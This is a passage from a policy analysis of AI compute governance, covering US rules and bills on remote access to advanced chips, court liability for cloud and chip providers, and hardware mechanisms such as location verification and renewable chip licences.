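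The Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the Senate's version, S. 3519, in December 2025. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods and technology, and only users from those four countries, Hong Kong and Macau. It is also limited to infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that covering only IaaS is too narrow.

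| Service | What the customer rents | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Bare machines | Covered | Covered | Cover it |
| PaaS | A managed environment for training or running models | Covered | Not covered | Cover it |
| Software as a service | A finished application or AI model | Appears to be covered | Not covered | Possible, with clear limits |

IAPS has the stronger argument on whether the law should cover platform as a service (PaaS) as well as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A company can train the same model on the same chips whether it installs its own software or uses the provider's, and a law limited to IaaS would encourage providers to avoid it by adding a few management tools and calling the result a platform. A PaaS provider can also see more of the customer's work, so it can comply more easily.

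Covering all software could also let the Bureau decide which foreigners may use American AI models. Its present authority over this is unclear. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not make clear whether using a model online counted as a transfer, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS thinks a carefully written law could settle what the Bureau may do. That is a fair argument for legislating on models, but the House bill does little to settle the Bureau's authority. Its definition would cover a chatbot, a chip-design program and an ordinary business application, and leave the Secretary to choose among them.

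Latham & Watkins reported in March 2026 that the Senate bill was in the Banking Committee. It was still there when IAPS wrote its brief, and it does not appear to have moved since. If the Senate does not pass a bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both versions will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Disputes over authority, wording and past deals

The best argument against the November rule comes from the bill's supporters. Lawler told the House that, under the laws and regulations at the time, physical export controls did not apply to remote access. McCormick said that the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" for companies that train AI models on chips they reach remotely. If the Bureau needed a new law to get this power, and Congress has not passed it, a data centre can reasonably ask what legal authority the Bureau has for the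 rule.

The Bureau answers that it is regulating chips. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and export law has long let officials ask what a buyer will do with a product, such as whether it will go into a missile. This argument is persuasive for new shipments. Sending racks to Jakarta is an export by any definition, and Aivres would need a licence for it because of the plan to rent them to INF Tech.

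The argument is less persuasive when the chips are already in place and only the tenant changes. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Bureau some support, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. But the Bureau spent years treating cloud customers as buyers of a service, not recipients of the hardware. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it. Testing the point in court would also be difficult, because the Act exempts the Bureau's rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations.

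The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. This does not make the rule invalid, since the Bureau issued it, but companies may find it harder to get reliable explanations from the officials who have to apply it.

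Several terms in the rule will need explaining. A data centre operator has to decide whether its sites form a "unified whole", whether a customer's video-ranking model is a commercial recommender system, and what "future export restrictions" would mean for it. The Bureau could still clarify these terms, since comments are open until 19 January 2027, but existing services need their licences only 29 days later, and the Bureau has not promised to revise anything by then. Some vagueness may be deliberate, because an exact technical definition of linked data centres would also show companies how to build ones that fall outside it. That is a reason to leave the Bureau some discretion over network design, but it doesn't justify being vague about the penalty.

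The most serious dispute for companies that relied on the old position is whether deals made before November were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". According to the preamble, a licence is already required to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China. If that includes chips bought by an Indonesian company with a Chinese tenant already lined up, Aivres may have needed a licence in 2025. If it includes only chips that the Chinese company itself receives, the sale was legal, as the lawyers consulted by the Wall Street Journal believed.

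The second reading fits the history better. According to Wiley Rein, US export controls before November did not stop data centres from offering remote access to places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. The 90-day period also suggests that the Bureau saw existing services as something to license from then on, since the consequence it named for continuing without a licence was a restriction on future exports. However, the three advisory opinions dealt with particular facts, and none approved a cluster bought for a Chinese customer, so a company that relied on them took some risk. Punishing that company would still be harsh, and would teach others not to trust the Bureau's published advice.

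The Bureau's May 2026 guidance did not require data centres that might hold unlicensed chips to stop using them, but only "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026). The Bureau could therefore later require them to stop. Crowell & Moring advises companies that find possible violations in their past sales to consider whether they can report themselves.

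## The case for liability in court

Supporters of liability would let people harmed by a customer's computation sue the provider that supplied the machines, and would make the provider pay if it could have prevented the harm cheaply. A court can wait until something has gone wrong, whereas a licensing office has to decide in advance which customers are too dangerous to serve. Each provider would choose its own precautions, such as interviewing large customers or watching for odd patterns of use. Since a provider that chose badly would pay for the resulting harm, the government would not need to know which precautions work.

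### When a third party should pay

Normally the victim sues the wrongdoer. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asked when the law should also impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries, but might be able to prevent it. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) drew on that work to argue that internet providers should be liable for some of the damage that computer viruses do. Its conditions for liability can be applied to compute providers with little change.

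The case for secondary liability starts with wrongdoers who can't be found or can't pay. Lichtman and Posner compare a delivery driver with the shop that employs him. If the driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for an accident, the law need not make the shop liable too, because he will demand higher wages or an indemnity for the risk, and the two will agree on sensible precautions. If he has no money, the shop can leave the liability with him and spend too little on safety measures such as good brakes. A hacker who rents machines under a false name presents the same problem as the driver with no money. There is less reason to sue the cloud provider of a large AI developer, because the developer can be identified and can pay for all but the largest harms.

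Liability is also more useful when the parties cannot settle the matter by contract. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack has probably never dealt with the company whose machines the attacker rented.

The third party must also be able to detect or deter the wrong. Lichtman and Posner thought internet providers could compare a customer's traffic with its past pattern, as banks do to catch stolen cards. Even where no precaution would help, liability could raise the price of a risky service and so reduce its use. They doubted that this alone justified liability, because a provider would pay for the harm its customers did to strangers without collecting anything for the good they did. The same is true of a cloud provider whose customers include both hackers and cancer researchers.

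A provider could meet all these conditions and still not deserve liability. A telephone company could stop some prank calls by monitoring its lines, but the loss of privacy and of legitimate calls would be worse than the pranks. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) goes further and calls gatekeeper liability regimes "difficult if not impossible to justify", because supporters must show that they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability does. That is hard to show when the wrongdoer is a solvent company, but much easier when the wrongdoer is anonymous.

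Lichtman and Posner also warned courts not to excuse a firm that has arranged to have no control. Their example was taxi companies that put each cab in a separate corporation. A cloud provider could do something similar by promising a customer never to suspend it, as Google and Amazon reportedly did in Project Nimbus. Confidential computing, which hides data from the provider, is a harder case because it also protects customers from data theft.

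### What screening is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud provider can screen its large customers for $5 million a year. Without screening, there is a 2% chance each year that one of them will use its machines to do $1 billion of harm. Screening would stop half of such harms, so its yearly benefit is:

2% × $1 billion × 50% = $10 million

That leaves $5 million after paying for the screening. But the provider will sometimes refuse a harmless customer, so screening is worthwhile only if those refusals cost the provider and customers less than $5 million a year in total.

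If the yearly chance of harm is 1% instead of 2%, or if screening stops a quarter of harms instead of half, the benefit falls to $5 million, and even one costly mistake makes screening a waste of money. Experience could hardly settle whether the yearly chance is 1% or 2%. The chance of going 50 years without an accident is 36% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower, so such a record would be consistent with either. A jury would have to choose between them just after an accident, when the risk looks obvious.

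### Aiding and abetting

Under current American law, most victims have little chance of winning a claim that the provider helped the wrongdoer. The US Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a man acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms for years.

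The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a company aids and abets a particular wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other. The companies had treated the Islamic State much like any other user, and nothing connected their services with the planning of the attack. At most, they had failed to act, and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal purposes.

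A cloud provider that rents eight chips to anyone with a credit card would have much the same defence, but that defence would be weaker in cases involving its largest customers. Goldman suggests in *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)* that plaintiffs would need to show some extraordinary or custom arrangement with the wrongdoer, and a contract for 30,000 linked chips is usually a custom arrangement. Microsoft's engineers reportedly worked with Unit 8200 every day. Even then, a victim would have to show that the provider knew about the wrongdoing, not only that it knew the customer well.

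Chipmakers are further removed from the harm. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The Supreme Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally. But it ruled for the manufacturers, partly because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales and the manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control. Nvidia could make the same argument about the Jakarta deal, where it sold only to Aivres. The argument would be harder to make about Firmus, because Nvidia shares its revenue.

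Foreign victims of foreign governments have lost another way to sue companies they accuse of helping those governments. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology helped the Chinese government persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The votes were 6–3 and 8–1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* concludes that the Court has "largely closed that door".

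If liability depends on what a provider actually knew, a provider that investigates its customers may be easier to sue than one that doesn't.

### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court's most recent ruling on service providers concerned copyright. Cox, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years that someone had used its customers' connections to share music illegally. Sony and other music companies complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

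In the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine justices sided with Cox. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service for that use. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

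If a customer trains a model on pirated books, a company that merely rents it the machines is therefore safe from liability, even after the publishers complain. Rented chips have many lawful uses, and few providers advertise them for piracy.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability, but rejected it in this case because a notice identified only a connection, not the person using it. That defence would be weaker for a cloud provider, whose largest customers are companies under contract. She also pointed out that the majority's rule would let a provider safely sign up a customer who admitted that a stricter rival had just cut him off for piracy. A cloud company that took in a customer like Unit 8200 after Microsoft's suspension would be in a similar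 position, though the claim against it would not be about copyright.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it may rule out aiding-and-abetting claims in copyright, while McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* suggests that the court's reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services, such as online marketplaces. The ruling does not decide victims' negligence claims against providers.

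### Negligence and the Texas chip suits

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the provider owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury, but need not prove that the provider meant to help the wrongdoer. Duty is the first obstacle, because American law does not usually make people responsible for controlling strangers. But Lichtman and Posner list exceptions, such as landlords who take too few precautions against crime and bars that serve drunk customers who then drive. North Dakota allowed suits against bars that served obviously drunk customers, while Arizona protected bars that merely served adults. A state could treat compute providers either way, and Section 230 does not clearly protect them.

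The most relevant test so far involves ordinary chips. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five suits in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics over five Russian attacks between 2023 and 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Willful Ignorance’*. The plaintiffs say the companies' chips guided the drones and missiles. According to Euronews (2025), the suits accuse the companies of having "weak compliance protocols" that let third parties supply Russia, not of supplying it directly. The Texas Lawbook reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of failing to take reasonable measures despite extensive notice from government agencies, investigators and the press.

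Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments had previously said they complied fully with sanctions and had left Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukrainians Are Suing American Tech Giants Over Russian Weapons*. They moved the suits to federal court within hours, and the court combined them. The plaintiffs first asked to return to state court but dropped the request in February 2026, citing new evidence of federal warnings to the three companies, The Texas Lawbook reports.

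At a hearing on 19 May 2026, described by Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, the companies asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the case. They made four main arguments:

- The plaintiffs have not shown that these companies' chips were in the weapons that hurt them, or that misconduct put them there.
- They have not shown any misconduct by the chipmakers.
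- Federal export law overrides state negligence claims about exports.
- The plaintiffs missed Texas's two-year deadline. (They reply that war suspends it.)

Intel and other chipmakers also said that the claims have no basis in Texas law, according to *Intel Says Texas Law Doesn't Support Russian Missile Claims* (Brewer, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Julian, answered that export rules already require companies to know their customers and look for warning signs. When the judge asked how anyone could know what ordinary care is, Julian replied, "Expert testimony and common sense." The judge said he would rule in the coming weeks, so the first serious challenge to the case was still undecided after the hearing.

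Julian's use of the export rules shows how a KYC duty could become the standard of care in a lawsuit, even if the statute or regulation behind it lets only the government punish a breach. But the defence based on federal law would grow stronger as export rules became more detailed. If that defence succeeds, the November 2026 rule on remote access could protect providers from state suits about the customers it covers.

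At least one similar suit has followed those in Texas. In August 2026, TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* reported a suit in Manhattan against Ubiquiti, which makes long-range wireless equipment.

### Proving that the provider made a difference

A cloud provider's victims would find it easier than the Ukrainians to trace who was involved in harming them. It may be impossible to tell which distributor sold a chip found in a wrecked missile, but a provider's billing records show which customer used which machines and when. Tracing the harm is harder if the customer trained a model on those machines and someone else later stole it and ran it elsewhere.

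Proving that more care would have prevented the injury is harder, because the customer might have passed the screening or rented from a competitor. In a civil case, the victim must usually show that the provider's carelessness was more likely than not the cause. In the invented example, screening stops exactly half of harms, so a victim whose only evidence is that average would lose. The provider could therefore skip a precaution worth $10 million a year without ever paying damages.

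Courts could instead award each victim half the loss. Some American courts do something similar for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery. Under this rule, the provider's expected damages would be 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year, which equals the value of screening.

### Negligence, strict liability or a safe harbour

Under strict liability, a provider pays for harm its customers cause, however careful it has been. Under a safe harbour, a provider is not liable for its customers' conduct if it meets a published standard. The table shows how much the provider in the example would spend per year, on average, on screening and damages under each rule. It leaves out lost business and assumes that victims can prove causation and recover their whole loss.

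| Rule | Provider does not screen | Provider screens |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $5 million |
| Negligence, where courts consider screening reasonable | $20 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $15 million |
| Safe harbour for screening, with liability for everyone else | $20 million | $5 million |
| Safe harbour for screening, with no liability behind it | $0 | $5 million |

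A negligence rule gives the provider a good reason to screen, but only if it can predict what a court will later consider reasonable. The rule also lets courts reduce the damages awarded to victims who were careless themselves. Lichtman and Posner thought this was important because computer users who expected their internet provider to pay might stop installing security software.

Under strict liability, the court does not have to judge the provider's screening, and providers gain from finding better methods. Suppose a new technique costs another $4 million a year and stops a further 30% of harms, which is worth $6 million. A provider under strict liability would buy it, while one that had already satisfied a court or a safe harbour would not. But even a careful provider would still pay $10 million a year for harm its screening cannot stop, and would pass this cost on to harmless customers.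 Lichtman and Posner left open the choice between negligence and strict liability.

A safe harbour offers the most certainty, and American copyright law has had one since 1998. It protects internet providers that adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. But as the last row of the table shows, providers have a reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions only if they would otherwise face liability. Sotomayor argued that the majority in *Cox* had made the copyright safe harbour obsolete, and Cox's lawyer conceded that it would no longer do anything.

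Congress would therefore have to create a liability for compute providers before a safe harbour could influence them. The safe harbour would also have to require substantial precautions, such as verifying who owns large customers, comparing their orders with their stated plans and acting on warnings. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's version would let providers rely on a customer's own word, so it would protect almost every provider. A stricter standard would still need regular updating, and someone in government would have to decide which precautions work, a decision that liability was supposed to leave to providers.

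### Harms too large to pay for

All the figures in the table assume that the provider can pay. A provider with only $200 million can't lose more than that, even if its customer does $1 billion of harm. Its expected loss without screening is $4 million a year. Screening would cost $5 million and save it half of that loss, or $2 million, so it would do better to take the risk. In this example, screening makes financial sense only for a provider with more than $500 million to lose. A large company could keep its exposure below that figure by putting each data centre in a separate subsidiary, much as the taxi companies did with their cabs.

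Lichtman and Posner acknowledged that their argument assumes the third party can pay, and that this may not be true in a catastrophe. Liability therefore protects least against the disasters that most worry many writers on advanced AI.

Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized harms. An insurer that had to pay the full $1 billion would want to know how a provider checked its customers and could charge careless providers more. But Lichtman and Posner reported in 2004 that insurers were refusing to offer substantial cover against viruses and worms, because one outbreak could hit many policyholders at once. A dangerous AI model that spread across many providers' machines could create the same problem.

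### Refusing the wrong customers

Critics of internet-provider liability worried more about excessive caution. The legal scholars Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), and Neal Katyal argued that an internet provider earns little from any one subscriber and so would drop anyone who looked risky. Suppose that in the invented example wrongful refusals cost $8 million a year, of which only $1 million is the provider's own lost profit. Screening then costs society $13 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The provider would still screen under either negligence or strict liability, because the customers it refuses bear most of the cost of its mistakes.

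Lichtman and Posner replied that many businesses benefit people who don't pay them. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, but that is no reason to relax the health code. They preferred to subsidise marginal internet users. A subsidy would help a customer facing a higher price, but not one whom every provider refuses. *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), a study of firms that police other firms, warns that badly designed duties to police others create "unaccountable authority". A liability rule by itself gives a refused customer no right of appeal.

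Liability would lead providers to turn away mainly small customers. A university lab that rents a few chips might bring in $2,000 of profit a year. If the provider saw even a one-in-100,000 chance that the lab's account would lead to a $1 billion harm, its expected liability would be $10,000, and it would turn the lab away. It would keep a customer worth $50 million in profit despite a 2% chance of the same harm, an expected liability of $20 million. Limiting liability to contracts above a certain amount of compute would protect the lab, but victims of small-scale misuse could then sue only whoever misused the compute.

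## The case for controls built into chips

A court may be unable to make a smuggler pay if he has moved a rack of chips to another country. Supporters of built-in controls would put part of the enforcement into the hardware. The chip designer would add a function that keeps working after the sale and lets a regulator learn roughly where the chip is, or stops the chip from running without permission.

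At present, a chip designer's responsibility mostly ends with the sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert them, and that they do not have to track each chip. Built-in controls would make it harder for them to claim they did not know. If Nvidia's records showed that chips sold to one Malaysian buyer repeatedly stopped reporting, a regulator could ask why Nvidia kept supplying that buyer. A company worried about liability therefore has a reason not to collect such records, which is an argument for requiring it by law to do so.

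### Locating a chip by timed signals

GPS is a poor way to find an AI chip. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and owners can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Most proposals for location verification use timed signals instead:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result at once.
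3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance. The private key is never supposed to leave the chip. The server needs only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.

The maximum distance follows from the speed of the signal:

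maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 milliseconds' travel away:

5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km

In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is nearer 1,000 km. The fibre figure is more realistic for an ordinary data centre, but a regulator dealing with smugglers should use the larger one, because radio signals travel through air at almost full speed. The total time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, so the true distance is usually well below the limit.

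Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok are within 1,500 km of it, but the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, are not. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both, although it doesn't show which of several countries the chip is in.

An owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little. If a chip in Jakarta took 15 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore because the cables were indirect, the check could only place it within 2,250 km of Singapore. That circle includes Hainan, so the check would fail to clear a chip that was where it should be. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in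 Jakarta would place the same chip within 300 km of that landmark.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* gave a limit of 79 km for an Nvidia B200 chip with many landmarks nearby and 298 km for an older V100 with fewer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes ways to estimate a chip's most likely position from several distances, which could help an owner find a stolen chip. But a dishonest owner could shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others, so the maximum distances are safer evidence.

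A smuggler can't simply move a chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Jakarta to respond in its place. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply. To avoid that delay, the smuggler would need to extract the key, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to do so. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

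It is much easier to disconnect the chip, so a regulator would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before someone visits the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timed signals reveal little before chips are installed, and smugglers often divert chips during shipping and storage.

Researchers have already shown that the basic method works on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article also reported estimates from researchers at IAPS, which published Avellar and Grunewald's study. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and a network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The landmarks would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is an eighth of the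 price of the racks in Jakarta.

Much of the favourable research comes from IAPS. *Tracking AI Chips*, a more sceptical study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also found significant shortcomings that earlier discussions had neglected. CSET recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, so that no company checks its own sales.

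More accurate location checks would not have helped with the Jakarta deal. INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia, where they were supposed to be, so they would have passed every check while a company in Shanghai used them.

### Signed reports of a chip's state

The signature in a location check proves only which chip replied. A fuller signed report, called an attestation, also covers the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. When the chip starts, it computes a short code from its firmware, and this code changes if anyone alters even one character of the firmware. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the code together. The verifier then compares the code with the codes of approved firmware versions.

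The chip holds the private key for this, but the designer holds the key that certifies that the other keys belong to genuine chips. Anyone who stole the designer's key could pass off a fake chip as real. Foreign buyers also have to trust that the designer kept no copies of the chips' private keys.

Modern Nvidia chips can already produce signed reports, mainly to support confidential computing. James Petrie, a hardware-security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location checks is already in the processors. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, and that regulators might need new chips. An owner who can reinstall old firmware can bring back a flaw that Nvidia has since fixed.

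Signed reports are harder to fake than server labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged smuggling scheme in which the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Dummy servers can't produce signed reports. But a genuine chip with approved firmware can still train a model for a blacklisted company, and its report would look the same as one from a legitimate customer's chip.

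Designers could also make chips that check their own location and do not run in the wrong region, a restriction called geofencing. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggests including signed network timings in the start-up process, so that a chip can distinguish North America from northeast Asia.

### Licences that run out

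Renewable licences give the regulator direct control over whether a chip runs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version in firmware:

1. The regulator writes a licence that allows a chip a certain amount of work, and signs it with its own private key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware, looks in its memory for an unused licence and verifies the regulator's signature.
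3. The chip runs normally and deducts from the allowance as its internal clock ticks.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for another licence and halts if there is none.

The owner can store several licences in advance, so the chip does not need an internet connection. More importantly, the regulator can stop a smuggled chip without finding it, by refusing to renew its licence. By contrast, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

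A shorter licence limits how much computation a smuggler can do before it expires. Suppose a smuggler diverts 2,304 chips, as many as INF Tech used, just after renewal. At an H100's speed and 40% utilisation, the chips could perform another 7 × 10^24 operations under a 90-day licence, about 70% of the European threshold. Under a seven-day licence, they could perform 5.5 × 10^23. But legitimate data centres would then need a government office to renew their licences every week, and a cyberattack on that office could stop their work.

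An owner who gets altered firmware to run could switch off the counter. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes making this much harder by spreading thousands of small security circuits through the chip. Each would perform one simple but necessary task, and would stop if it had not recently received authorisation. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that do the computing. The proposal is for future chips and would do nothing about those already in use. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers would probably include licensing only if a law or treaty required it.

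The regulator's key is far more dangerous than the keys used for location checks. Whoever controls it can idle every licensed chip by refusing renewals, whether over a dangerous training run or a trade dispute. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences. Requiring signatures from several countries would make theft less useful, but it would also let any one of them block a renewal.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

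Nvidia introduced optional software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It let customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States.

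The Chip Security Act would require such checks. The table uses the version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

| | Fleet Intelligence in 2025 | Nvidia's rule of December 2026 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Customers who choose to | Neoclouds based outside the US | Companies that export AI data-centre chips or transfer them abroad |
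| Purpose | Managing a customer's own chips | Verifying identity and location for government audits | Detecting illegal diversion to China and other listed countries |
| Who can drop it | The customer or Nvidia | Nvidia | Congress, though the Commerce Secretary could grant waivers on limited grounds |

Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies send abroad. The Secretary could accept any of these:

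- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site;
- statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server;
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so owners could prepare if they knew the date. The criticism is fair, although the Secretary could require surprise visits.

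The Act would extend chip designers' responsibility beyond the sale. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and the companies guarding the chips to supply that information. The final rule could require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and so would foundries that didn't design the chips they make.

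Industry groups have questioned whether any of this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's chief executive has since told the Senate Banking Committee that the company developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible on Nvidia's recent chips when the owner cooperates. How well they work against an owner who tampers with them is still uncertain.

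The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Act among the bill's contents. As of 9 December both chambers still had to vote on the bill, and the negotiators may have changed the June wording.

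### The H20 dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful in order to sell it in China. Transformer wrote that the American tracking bill had probably fuelled the Chinese government's concerns. Nvidia said in August that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any.

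Nvidia argues that a hidden way into a chip is a security risk because the wrong people will gain access to it. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let the authorities read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and it failed commercially. The comparison applies well to renewable licences, since a stolen key or a faulty update could affect data centres worldwide. It applies much less well to timed signals, which neither read a customer's data nor stop the chip.

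The objection about sales applies to both. If foreign governments distrust chips that an American agency can track, they may buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, despite its less capable chips. Secrecy makes this distrust worse. In the same month as Nvidia's statement, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). One lost order the size of Indosat's would equal eight years of spending on the most expensive landmark network in the IAPS estimates.

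However, the H20 dispute is weak evidence of how many sales chipmakers would lose if their chips could be tracked. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again only in July, and China was already encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia could also legally sell the H20 in China, so there would have been no reason to check that it was outside the country.

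### Narrow functions that buyers can inspect

Researchers who support location checks reply that regulators can have them without a kill switch. Grunewald told Transformer that the time a chip takes to reply can show that it is no farther away than its intended buyer. The method does not reveal an exact address or expose the data on the chip. Nvidia could publish the code for such a simple function, and buyers could hire their own experts to confirm that it only signs a random number and returns it.

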